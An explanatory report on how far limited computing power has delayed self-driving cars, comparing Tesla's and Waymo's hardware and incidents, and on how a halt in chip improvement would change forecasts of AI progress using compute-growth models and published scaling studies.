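If a car drives safely, its computer is sufficient, but a smaller one might have been sufficient too. The minimum depends on the car's equipment and where it drives. A laser scanner measures distances that a camera-only system has to infer, a detailed map means the car doesn't have to work out every lane, and a shuttle on a fixed route meets fewer surprises than a car that must go anywhere. The minimum also depends on the safety standard, because a system that handles common situations well may need a much larger model for rare ones. Finally, FlashDrive shows that better software can reduce the computing needed for the same model by a factor of almost five.

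The human brain can drive a car on about 20 watts, which proves that physics allows driving at that power. But it is a poor benchmark for how much computing a car needs. The brain isn't a digital chip, and estimates of its computing power in operations per second differ by many powers of ten, depending on which details of its cells matter. Nobody knows what share of its computing power driving uses. A person learning to drive already has years of experience of how people and objects move, which a driving model has to get from its training data. A digital computer might need much more computing power than the brain because its software is less efficient, or much less because it only has to drive.

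## Has a lack of computing power held self-driving cars back?

A lack of computing power has held some self-driving cars back, but it explains only a small part of the delay. Tesla sold cars whose computers turned out too weak for full autonomy, but better chips already existed when it built those cars, so the limits of transistors weren't to blame. When today's robotaxis fail, it is mostly for reasons other than a lack of computing power.

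### What exists in late 2026

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, runs the largest driverless service in the United States. It operates in 15 metropolitan areas (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), though other counts give 13 or 14, depending on the date and on what counts as one area. The company reported "over half a million trips each week" in a November statement quoted by the forecasting site FutureSearch. Its fleet has 4,488 cars. In California alone, Waymo completed 1,528,823 rides in September, 50% more than a year earlier, according to state data cited in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

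Tesla's driverless service is much smaller. It covers eight cities in Texas and Florida, according to 每经网's *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (2026). Tesla now has more driverless vehicles registered in Texas than Waymo, 1,507 against 1,321, but a registered car isn't necessarily carrying passengers, according to IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). Mileage is a better measure of each service's size. In its best week up to late October, Tesla's fleet drove 558,000 miles without a supervisor in the car. Waymo had averaged 3.9 million a week in the spring, seven times as many, according to Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide run the leading driverless services.

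### What is still missing

None of the American services works everywhere or all the time. Waymo paused its San Francisco Bay Area service on 23 November because of storms and began gradually restarting it two days later. Earlier in the year, it had to issue a recall over flooded roads.

Waymo has also taken its cars off freeways nationwide, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. It had opened freeway driving in only five of its areas. The move came after California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November because they kept driving into construction zones.

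Nobody can yet buy a car that drives itself everywhere without supervision. Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (FSD) has 1.7 million paying users, but they have to watch the road. In December 2026 Tesla planned to sell a few Cybercabs, two-seaters without a steering wheel or pedals, from $29,990. If a Cybercab gets stuck, its owner can't take over and drive it. Tesla's staff currently move stuck cars remotely, and the software that would let owners do this isn't finished, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026).

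Waymo's cars also need remote help. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops in California between July and September at which Waymo's remote staff assisted a car, or about 4 per 100 rides and one every 205 miles. At that rate, a private car driven 13,000 miles a year would need help more than once a week. A taxi company can staff a control room for this, but a carmaker with millions of customers would find it much harder.

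### The cars that were too weak

Tesla's history provides the best evidence that computing has been a bottleneck. 硅谷101's *让人类交出方向盘* (2026) traces its driving computers from 2014, when the first used one forward camera and a chip with 256 megabytes of memory. In October 2016 Tesla moved to eight cameras and an NVIDIA computer, and announced that all its new cars had the hardware for full self-driving. Ten months later it added another processor as a backup. In 2019 it replaced the NVIDIA computer with HW3, which was built around Tesla's own chip and had more than five times the neural-network performance of the old one. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said then that the cars had everything they needed except better software.

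In January 2025 Musk told investors that Tesla would have to replace the HW3 computers of customers who had bought FSD, probably because HW3 is much less powerful than its successor, AI4. IT之家's *马斯克：特斯拉AI4芯片潜力还没榨干，AI5先给Optimus人形机器人用* (2026) lists HW3 at 144 TOPS and AI4 at about 500, with 32 gigabytes of memory. Tesla's driving models grew until they no longer fitted the older computer. 硅谷101 reports that the software team had complained all along about having too little computing power.

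So Tesla's first two promises failed at least partly because the cars' computers weren't powerful enough. But a limit on shrinking transistors didn't cause HW3's shortage of computing power. Its chip was made on a 14-nanometre process, which one of Tesla's former hardware managers describes as relatively mature. By the time HW3 reached customers in 2019, phones with 7-nanometre chips had been on sale for months. Tesla could also have installed more chips per car. It chose a cheap computer and a proven process, and underestimated how much computing the software would need. Nobody knew the minimum, so any carmaker that settled on its hardware years before finishing its software could have made the same mistake.

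### Is AI4 enough?

Musk now says computing is no longer the problem. On 22 November 2026, a Tesla owner asked him on X when the next chip, AI5, would arrive in new cars. He replied that AI5 was meant for Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, and that cars would keep AI4, which was "enough to solve superhuman driving". Faisal (2026), in *Musk Says Tesla's AI5 Chip Is for Optimus, Not Your Car*, notes that Musk had written in January that AI5 would "make the cars almost perfect". In April he said AI4 was enough to make cars much safer than human drivers. At Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December he changed the plan again, saying cars would move to AI5 in a few years because AI4's manufacturing process is getting old.

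His opinion is therefore weak evidence, even apart from his commercial interest. Tesla's record with the chip is more informative. AI4 has been in new Teslas since 2023, when the software still needed a driver ready to take over at any moment. In January 2026 Tesla began counting miles driven without a safety monitor, in cars with the same computer. If computing power had been the main obstacle in those three years, the cars shouldn't have improved that much without a new chip.

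At the December meeting, Musk said that FSD runs about ten times more efficiently on AI4 than it did in early 2025. He often thought the chip had reached its limit, and each time the engineers doubled its performance again. Version 15 of the software has about ten times as many weights as version 14 and still runs on AI4.

It isn't clear what "ten times more efficient" means. If the same driving took a tenth of the operations, HW3 would be more than fast enough to run the software that AI4 ran in early 2025, since AI4 is only about 3.5 times as fast. But Tesla hasn't made HW3 cars driverless. There are three possible explanations, all of which may be true: the early 2025 software wasn't good enough on any computer, memory limits HW3 more than arithmetic does, or the tenfold figure measures something looser than the number of operations.

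Two people familiar with the matter told The Information that Musk had decided to abandon AI4.5, a modest upgrade planned for Tesla's cars. This decision is also hard to interpret. It may mean that Tesla wasn't desperate for more computing power in its cars, but cost could explain it just as well. Memory prices had soared, and Tesla had already cut the planned memory from 32 gigabytes to 24.

AI4 is also still unproven at scale. Tesla said in early December that its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, couldn't tell whether this included supervised driving. Waymo had reached 271 million driverless miles by the end of June. AI4 is clearly enough for driverless taxis in parts of Texas and Florida, with remote help available, but it isn't yet known whether it is enough for a private car on any road.

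### Computing for training

Self-driving cars need computing power to train the driving model as well as to run it in the car. Waymo reported in 2025 that its driving models improve as it uses more computing power to train them. Musk said in December that the more computing power Tesla uses for training, the more efficiently the model runs in the car. He called training one of Tesla's largest expenses and estimated that the company has about ten times as much computing power for it as all other carmakers combined.

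Scarce computing probably slowed self-driving cars most by limiting training. In 2016, training today's driving models would have cost more than a car company would pay, however good the computer in the car was. But a shortage of computing for training is also the easiest kind to fix with money, because a company can buy more chips or run them for longer, and the car doesn't have to carry them.

Tesla's supposed lead also shows that computing isn't sufficient. If Musk's estimate is even roughly right, the carmaker with by far the most computing for training still drives a fraction of Waymo's driverless miles. (Waymo isn't a carmaker and can draw on Alphabet's data centres, so his comparison may leave out the competitor that matters most.)

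### Why AI5 is late

Tesla's AI5 chip may not reach its cars in large numbers until 2028, reportedly because factory capacity is limited rather than because chip progress has run out. Faisal (2026), in *Tesla's AI5 Chip Goes to TSMC Affiliate GUC*, cites a report in Taiwan's *Commercial Times* that the design company Global Unichip has won the work on AI5. Global Unichip has a limited share of TSMC's 3-nanometre production and is expected to give priority to server chips for Google and Microsoft. TSMC should have more capacity by 2028.

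Data centres are outbidding carmakers for chips with 3-nanometre transistors. The physics of these transistors isn't in doubt, since TSMC has made them in volume for years. A carmaker could still experience the shortage as a hardware limit, and it might last as long as the AI boom, but it would end when somebody built more factories or demand fell.

### Rare events

Waymo's recent failures show that construction zones hold its cars back. The trouble began in the spring. After more than a dozen incidents, Waymo stopped driving on freeways and recalled nearly 4,000 cars (Miller, 2026, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*). It updated the software and returned to freeways at the end of July. According to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, its cars drove into closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6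 November, and three more cars did so on 9 November, but nobody was hurt.

Eleven incidents in 40 days is a low rate for the distance Waymo's cars drove. They covered 3.9 million miles a week in the spring and about 6 million by late November, which works out to between 22 and 34 million miles in those 40 days. There was therefore one incident for every 2 to 3 million miles, although most of the miles were on ordinary streets. A person who drives 13,000 miles a year would need more than 150 years to cover 2 million. Engineers can't easily collect thousands of examples of something this rare, and closed lanes don't all look alike.

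A bigger model in the car might handle such cases better. NVIDIA's driving model, for example, left the road less often in difficult simulations when it had time to reason. But the recalls suggest that Waymo's problem isn't mainly hardware. They cover both the fifth and sixth generations of its system, so the newer equipment didn't prevent the failures. The second recall concerned cars that didn't stay stopped when a police officer signalled to them, and Waymo fixed that with new software before it filed the notice. Waymo doesn't yet have a final remedy for the closed lanes.

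### Proving that a car is safe

Even a car that drives perfectly needs time to prove it. American drivers cause roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose a company wants to be 95% confident that its cars do better, and that they never kill anyone during the test. If their true rate were the human one, the chance of seeing no deaths in m miles would be e^(−rm), where r is deaths per mile. The company has to drive until that chance falls to 5%:

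m = ln(20) / r = 3.0 / (1.2 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 250 million miles

Waymo's cars averaged about 1,000 miles a week each in the spring. At that rate, a fleet of 100 cars would need 48 years to complete the test. Waymo's whole fleet would need a little over a year at its spring pace, and Tesla's would need more than eight years at the pace of its best week in October. A single death would lengthen the test. A major software change would too, because miles driven with the old version are weaker evidence about the new one.

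Injuries are more common than deaths, so evidence about them arrives sooner. Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (February 2026) reports 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 127 million miles. The comparison is Waymo's own, but it covers a large number of miles. Tesla's robotaxi safety report lists no injuries and no airbag deployments between 22 January and 18 October, according to 财闻's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026). This is encouraging, but it is almost no evidence about deaths, because human drivers would cause only about 0.12 deaths in 10 million miles.

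Faster computers can help by simulating more miles of driving, but simulation can't entirely replace driving on real roads, because it includes only the surprises that somebody thought of or had already recorded.

### Sensors, money and permission

Sensors were once an obstacle, mostly because of their price. When Tesla started developing self-driving in 2013, it hoped to work with Google, whose project later became Waymo. According to 硅谷101, Musk found Google's combination of laser scanners and detailed maps too expensive. The single camera Tesla used instead didn't cover the sides or rear of the car, and no processor could have made up for that. But Tesla has fitted its cars with eight cameras since 2016, and Google had laser scanners before that. For the past decade, the choice of sensors has therefore affected cost and reliability more than whether driverless cars were possible.

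Money limits how fast the services grow. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026 and later borrowed another $5 billion. Stumpf reports in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* that the company wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. It had 4,488 in late November, so it will almost certainly miss the first target. Each car also needs somewhere to charge and somebody to clean it. Hubbard found that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California between July and September had no passenger. A better chip would change few of these costs.

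Regulators have slowed some services and let others grow. In August, California allowed Waymo to expand across 18 counties, and in November it banned the cars from freeways. Tesla operates mostly in Texas and Florida, where the rules are looser. In January 2026, Musk expected Europe and China to approve FSD within a month. In December he was still waiting for both approvals, for reasons unrelated to chips, and hoped to get them by the end of the year.

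Regulation is not a wholly separate cause, though, because stricter rules often reflect rare failures or missing proof of safety. California's DMV, for example, called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" because of what the cars had done. In Texas, where permission is relatively easy to get, driverless cars still operate only in certain cities.

Rare events and the time needed to prove safety have probably delayed self-driving cars more than anything else. Computing is the next largest cause, mainly because of the cost of training and Tesla's decision to install small computers early.

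### If transistors had stopped shrinking in 2016

If transistors had stopped shrinking in 2016, when the best factories made 14- and 16-nanometre chips, designers could still have invented better circuits and software. They could have built car computers from chips like HW3's 14-nanometre ones, each of which performs 72 TOPS on about 36 watts.

Seven HW3 chips would match the 500 TOPS of today's AI4 computer and draw about 250 watts. In slow city traffic, where an electric car might use 3.75 kilowatts for driving, this would reduce the car's range by about 6%. The chips would fit in a box under a seat, though they would need a good cooling system.

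They wouldn't be very expensive either. An HW3 chip measures 260 square millimetres, so about 230 fit on a wafer. If three-quarters of them work and a wafer costs $5,000 (an assumption, since prices are private), each good chip costs about $29 and seven cost about $200. Memory, boards and assembly would add much more, but even at five times the cost of the silicon, the computer would cost about $1,000.

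Seven chips wouldn't do everything that two AI4 chips can. Engineers would have to divide the model among the seven, and moving data between them would take time and energy. Some of the 500 TOPS would go unused, so a real system might need ten chips or more. Still, Tesla's current robotaxis run on AI4, and a car could carry an equivalent built with 2016 transistors.

Waymo's service also suggests that a lack of computing power hasn't held self-driving cars back. Waymo doesn't publish its computers' specifications, but two-thirds of its registered cars in Texas are Jaguars, which carry the fifth-generation system it introduced in 2020. Unless Waymo has since replaced the computers, most of its Texas cars drive on chips that were available six years ago.

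Training would have been affected more. NVIDIA's best data-centre chip of 2016, the P100, had about 25 million transistors per square millimetre, and the H100 has about 98 million. If chip manufacturing had stopped improving in 2016, a chip with the H100's design would have needed roughly four times as much silicon and, going by Dally's estimate of what manufacturing contributed, up to 2.5 times as much electricity. Older wafers are cheaper, so the cost of the silicon would have risen by less than its area. A company training today's driving models might have had to pay a few times more or wait a few years longer.

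The freeze could also come later, at the 7-nanometre class of process that Tesla uses for AI4. That would affect the successors to today's robotaxis, but not today's robotaxis themselves. AI5 should have 2,500 TOPS of computing power, about five times as much as a whole AI4 computer. The table shows what it would take to reach each target without smaller transistors. It uses NVIDIA's 8-nanometre Orin for the later freeze, because Tesla doesn't publish AI4's power consumption. The number of Orins needed depends on whether the software can achieve the chip's sparse rating.

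| Shrinking stops at | Target | Chips needed | Power | City range lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 nm | AI4 computer, 500 TOPS | 7 HW3 | 250 W | 6% |
| 14 nm | AI5, 2,500 TOPS | 35 HW3 | 1,260 W | 25% |
| 7–8 nm | AI4 computer, 500 TOPS | 2 AI4 | not published | already in use |
| 7–8 nm | AI5, 2,500 TOPS | 10–20 Orin | 600–1,200 W | 14–24% |

Estimates for AI5 itself range from 250 to 800 watts, so smaller transistors would save a good deal of power but wouldn't determine whether self-driving is possible. The two freezes also give surprisingly similar results, because HW3 does only one job and does it efficiently, which makes up for most of the disadvantage of its older process.

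A robotaxi operator could bear the extra expense. If an AI4 computer costs $1,000 to make, five cost $5,000, or less than 2 cents a mile over a working life of 300,000 miles. The lost range would mean charging more often. But for a private buyer, $5,000 is a sixth of the price of a Cybercab, and most private cars are parked for about 95% of the day. A private car may also need the larger computer more than a taxi does, because its owner expects it to go anywhere and has no control room to call when it gets stuck.

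## How much would slower hardware progress change forecasts of AI?

If transistors had stopped shrinking in 2016, it would have hindered training a driving model more than running one. Forecasts of AI in general also depend mostly on training, because models have become more capable as developers have used more computing to train them. On current trends, better chips contribute only about an eighth of the growth in that computing. If chips stopped improving, AI would be delayed by months rather than decades, unless companies also stopped increasing their spending.

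### The growth equation

Effective training compute is the amount of computing that goes into a model, adjusted for the quality of the methods:

effective compute = spending × price-performance × training time × algorithmic progress

Spending is the value of the hardware used for the training run. Multiplying it by operations per second per dollar and by the length of the run gives the raw number of operations. Algorithmic progress is a multiplier on that number, so if new methods reach the same result with half the operations, each operation counts as two.

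Epoch AI estimates that the raw computing used to train leading language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020. If price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year, doubling every two years, and training runs don't get longer, spending has to grow 3.6-fold a year to make up the rest. That is plausible, since Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that total spending on computing is growing 3-fold a year at OpenAI and 4-fold at Anthropic. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates algorithmic progress at 3.5-fold a year, though its 95% interval runs from 1.9 to 37.

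At these rates, effective compute grows 5 × 3.5 = 17.5-fold a year. The table shows what happens when one or two of the factors stop growing.

| Scenario | Growth per year | Years to grow 1,000-fold | Years to grow 1,000,000-fold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All trends continue | 17.5 times | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Price-performance freezes | 12.5 times | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| Spending freezes | 4.9 times | 4.3 | 8.7 |
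| Both freeze | 3.5 times | 5.5 | 11.0 |

If spending is still growing, a freeze in price-performance delays a thousandfold increase by about four months. The delay rises to 14 months once spending has stopped growing, because better chips would otherwise provide a fifth of the remaining growth.

The rate of algorithmic progress is the least certain input. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing needed 12-fold and better models cut it 3.7-fold, a combined gain of only about 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, if chips stopped improving while spending kept growing, a thousandfold increase would come six to seven months later than otherwise, instead of four.

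### When electricity becomes the main cost

Price-performance combines the price of the chip with the price of running it, and a freeze would affect them differently. A frozen design could still get cheaper as its factory paid off the machines and competitors caught up. But it would need just as much electricity as long as it performed the same number of operations per joule. The table shows what would happen if an H100 got cheaper than it was in 2023 and nothing else changed.

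| Price of the chip | Electricity over five years | Electricity's share of the total | Saving if efficiency doubled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $30,000 | $3,000 | 9% | 5% |
| $3,000 | $3,000 | 50% | 25% |
| $300 | $3,000 | 91% | 45% |

Today, an owner would hardly notice if efficiency stopped improving, but if chips cost $300, better efficiency would be almost the only way left to lower the total cost. Even if the chips were free, the total cost would be only 11 times lower than in 2023.

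A data centre may also be unable to buy more power at any price. One of the largest AI data centres, in New Carlisle, Indiana, has a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. If the grid can't supply more power to a site like that, its owner can add computing power only by installing more efficient chips.

### A slower rate or a hard cap

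Effective compute is the product of four factors, so if one stopped growing, effective compute would keep growing, but more slowly. It would still reach any given level, with longer delays for higher levels. It would stop growing only if all four factors did, and then any capability that required more effective compute would never arrive.

One-off gains in computing affect forecasts less than the rate of growth does. A company that trained for 12 months instead of 4 would get three times the computing, which is equal to less than five months of growth on current trends. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) notes that long-range forecasts are much more sensitive to the doubling rate than to constant factors.

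The last row of the first table may be far too optimistic, because it assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same pace on a fixed amount of computing. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which also need chips. Whitfill and colleagues put this into two equations:

Y = F(A · C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here C is the computing used for training, A is the algorithmic multiplier and E is the computing used for experiments. The parameter β measures how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ measures how much additional experiments help. Y is the time horizon, the length of the software tasks, in human working time, that an AI agent completes with 50% reliability. This measure comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. F is whatever function links effective compute to the time horizon.

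If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. From 2019 to 2025, computing power grew steadily and the time horizon doubled about every seven months. Whitfill and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, the two growth rates must then be proportional, so halving the growth rate of computing power would halve that of the time horizon.

A chip freeze would therefore slow AI progress more than the first table implies. Cutting the growth of computing from 5-fold to 3.6-fold a year would slow the growth of the time horizon by about 21%, so it would double every nine months instead of every seven. AI would then take 51 months instead of 41 to advance from three-hour tasks to month-long ones (167 working hours).

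If computing stopped growing altogether, algorithms would improve far less. With β = 1, for example, the second equation adds the same amount to A every year, and after five and a half years algorithms would be 8 times as good as at the start, compared with 1,000 times in the table. If chips stopped improving and budgets stopped growing, the forecast would depend almost entirely on how much research can achieve without more experiments.

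### How a slowdown delays longer tasks

Whitfill and colleagues modeled a slowdown in spending. They used OpenAI's projections of its computing costs up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028, and assumed that spending would keep growing at the 2029–2030 rate after that. They also assumed that computing per dollar would keep improving as it did from 2018 to 2025, so if chips stopped improving, the delays would be longer than those they found.

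In this scenario, AI agents complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. They reach 80% reliability on those tasks seven years later than the trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after growth slows. A freeze in chip progress would also have a larger effect in those years. If spending grew only 1.5-fold a year and price-performance 1.4-fold, a freeze would remove 45% of the remaining growth in computing.

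The evidence for the proportional relationship is suggestive but limited. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms. Ten times as much training compute went with a time horizon about 2.8 times as long. This relationship held roughly across about a 10,000-fold range of compute, with signs of flattening at the highest levels. When they allowed for the flattening, the delay for week-long tasks grew from two years to seven.

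The model's most debatable assumption is that a shortage of computing, rather than researchers, limits the search for better algorithms. Adding human researchers to the model changes little. Halving the growth of computing then reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. AI systems that do research could change the result much more, and the model rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves itself ever faster on existing hardware. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* expects substantial automation of AI research once time horizons reach tens of hours. There are signs that this is under way. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at market prices, has recently been doubling roughly every month.

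But some algorithms help only at a large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a method that improves efficiency by 10% in a small training run and fourfold in a run 100,000 times as large. If many methods are like that, the factors in the growth equation aren't independent, and part of what looks like algorithmic progress would disappear if computing stopped growing. Davidson guesses that the effect is small, because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, and scale changes little in that time.

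### Ceilings in forecasting models

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors was the best-known attempt to forecast AI from hardware trends. Cotra first estimated how much computing it would take, using 2020 algorithms, to train a transformative AI, one that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* explains that this estimate combined six comparisons with biology. Cotra then projected hardware prices, improvements in algorithms and spending to estimate when somebody could afford the training run.

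Cotra capped the improvement in hardware price-performance at a factor of about a million. That ceiling looks too high for conventional chips. If chips were free and electricity cost the same as now, an operation on an H100 would be 11 times cheaper. Reaching the estimated physical limit of efficiency, about 207 times the H100's, would bring the total to about 2,300 times cheaper. The H100 was at most a few times better per dollar than the chips of 2020, so the improvement since 2020 would still be far below a million. Going much further would require much cheaper electricity or a different technology.

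The lower ceiling would have made little difference to Cotra's central forecast. At one doubling every two and a half years, a 2,300-fold improvement in price-performance takes 28 years, so the gains would have continued from the H100's time until about 2050. The uncertainty about how much computing would be needed was also far larger than the uncertainty about hardware. Cotra said in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) that the model's estimate of the computing needed spanned about 22 orders of magnitude.

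The forecast has turned out too slow. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits the report with foreseeing the importance of scale, but says a timeline centred on the 2050s is no longer plausible. It says most estimates now fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

In *GATE*, Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy, hardware and software both slow down gradually as they approach a maximum. For hardware,

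growth rate = g · (log H_max − log H) / (log H_max − log H₀)

where H is computing per dollar, H₀ is its starting value and g is the growth rate without a limit. Suppose H can rise 200-fold and g corresponds to 1.4-fold growth a year. The first factor of 14, which is half of the distance on a logarithmic scale, would take 11 years instead of 8. The second would take far longer, because the growth rate has halved by then and keeps falling.

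*GATE* also sets a heat-based cap on the world's total computing. It multiplies an efficiency of 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, close to the estimated limit for four-bit arithmetic, by 1% of the solar energy that reaches Earth in a year. The result is 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year, which would take about 80 times as much energy as humanity now uses from all sources.

This cap is too distant to affect most forecasts. *GATE* counts an H100 as performing 3 × 10²² operations a year, so 100 data centres the size of New Carlisle would perform about 2 × 10³⁰ a year. If that total grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach the cap in 20 years. Using the limit for 16-bit arithmetic instead would lower the cap by a factor of 16, but the total would reach it only three years sooner.

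The model's economic frictions matter much sooner. A chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, and the cost of adding computing rises more than quadratically with the speed of expansion. *GATE* also assumes that hardware loses about 30% of its value a year, partly because better chips make it obsolete. If chips stopped improving, owners would avoid that part of the loss and could keep their chips until they broke, which would offset some of the damage.

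### The warning of 2020

The same year as Cotra's report, Neil Thompson and three colleagues published *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*. They found that progress in tasks such as image recognition and translation depended heavily on more computing. In theory, the computing needed grows with at least the fourth power of the improvement, so halving the error takes at least 16 times as much. In practice, they found that it grew faster than that. They concluded that progress along the same lines would soon become too expensive, too technically demanding and too harmful to the environment, so researchers would have to find much more efficient methods or move away from deep learning.

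Scaling laws for language models have the same structure. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, writes the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, as

L = L_min + K · C^(−κ)

where L_min is the lowest loss possible, C is training compute and K is a constant. With the value that Lu uses for κ, 0.063, halving the part of the loss above the minimum takes about 60,000 times as much computing. Lu argues that progress therefore requires efficiency to keep doubling.

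Lu's own formula implies a less drastic effect. With a constant energy budget and efficiency that doubles every two years, the excess loss falls by 25% in ten years. If efficiency never improves, it still falls by 14%, because the same machines keep adding to the total computation. Progress would slow seriously but not stop. The formula also leaves out growing budgets, which have contributed more than better chips since 2020.

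Thompson and colleagues were right that progress would need vast amounts of computing. At 5-fold growth a year, training runs become about 3,000 times as large in five years. Anthropic's spending on computing rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. But deep learning hasn't stalled. Investors have paid far more than seemed reasonable in 2020, and efficiency has improved. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Their economic warning could still come true if revenue doesn't catch up with the spending.

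### What has happened to chips and forecasts

The supply of computing power for AI is still growing quickly, but more slowly than in 2023. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, a doubling every nine months. In 2023 it had grown about sixfold. Growth may be slowing further, but the signs aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before NVIDIA's next generation of chips.

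Much of the growth in computing power comes from making more chips. Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and the total computing power of those shipments doubled, so the average chip was only about 1.2 times as powerful. However, raw operations somewhat understate what newer chips can do. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

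AI progress hasn't slowed, even though chip supply has grown more slowly. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch's index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speed-up began roughly when developers started to focus on reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Chips from the 2023 surge were still training models later, which may explain part of the speed-up, but hardware alone can't easily explain all of it.

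A more recent acceleration concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's own measurements in Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*. They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on code from OpenAI that the models hadn't seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. (This is the same Cotra who wrote the 2020 report.)

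Chips didn't become seven times better in February, so the cause has to be larger training runs, better methods or a problem with the data. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once, using two years of accumulated research and computing. Consistent with this, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. If gw is right, the recent pace won't last.

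The loss is also an incomplete measure of progress. OpenAI tested its models on a small set of data, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4 despite a similar loss, so a forecast based only on pretraining would have missed most of the progress between them.

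Forecasters have mostly been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with the results:

| Question | Forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
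| Time horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |

The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd also found that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and economic output so far.

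These results are a reason to distrust forecasts that hardware limits will soon halt AI progress. But chips kept improving throughout the period, so the results don't show what would happen if hardware stopped improving. They also don't test Whitfill and colleagues' scenario, in which the slowdown begins around 2028.

### Money, power and factories

Current trends will probably end for economic reasons long before transistors reach a physical limit. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that five of the largest cloud companies were on track, by the third quarter of 2026, to be spending more on new equipment and buildings than their businesses brought in as cash. Beyond that point, they have to borrow, use up savings or find new investors. If Anthropic's spending on computing kept growing fourfold a year, it would reach about $2.6 trillion in three years.

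Power is just as tight. The record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. New Carlisle cost about $35 billion. Four years at the same pace would lead to a site with 116 times its computing power:

| Chips over the four years | Power | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Improve 1.4-fold a year in efficiency and price | 33 gigawatts | $1.1 trillion |
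| Don't improve | 127 gigawatts | $4.1 trillion |

All the AI chips in the world together currently draw tens of gigawatts, so a single 33-gigawatt site is hard to imagine by 2030, even with better chips. If chips stopped improving, the record would reach that power in just under three years instead of four, so the limits of power and money would arrive about a year sooner.

Chip factories also limit how fast training runs can grow. The largest runs have been growing 5-fold a year but the supply of chips only 2.5-fold, so the largest run's share of the world's AI computing doubles each year. At that rate, if its share were 2% today, it would reach 100% in less than six years. Companies could build more factories, but would have to order them years in advance.

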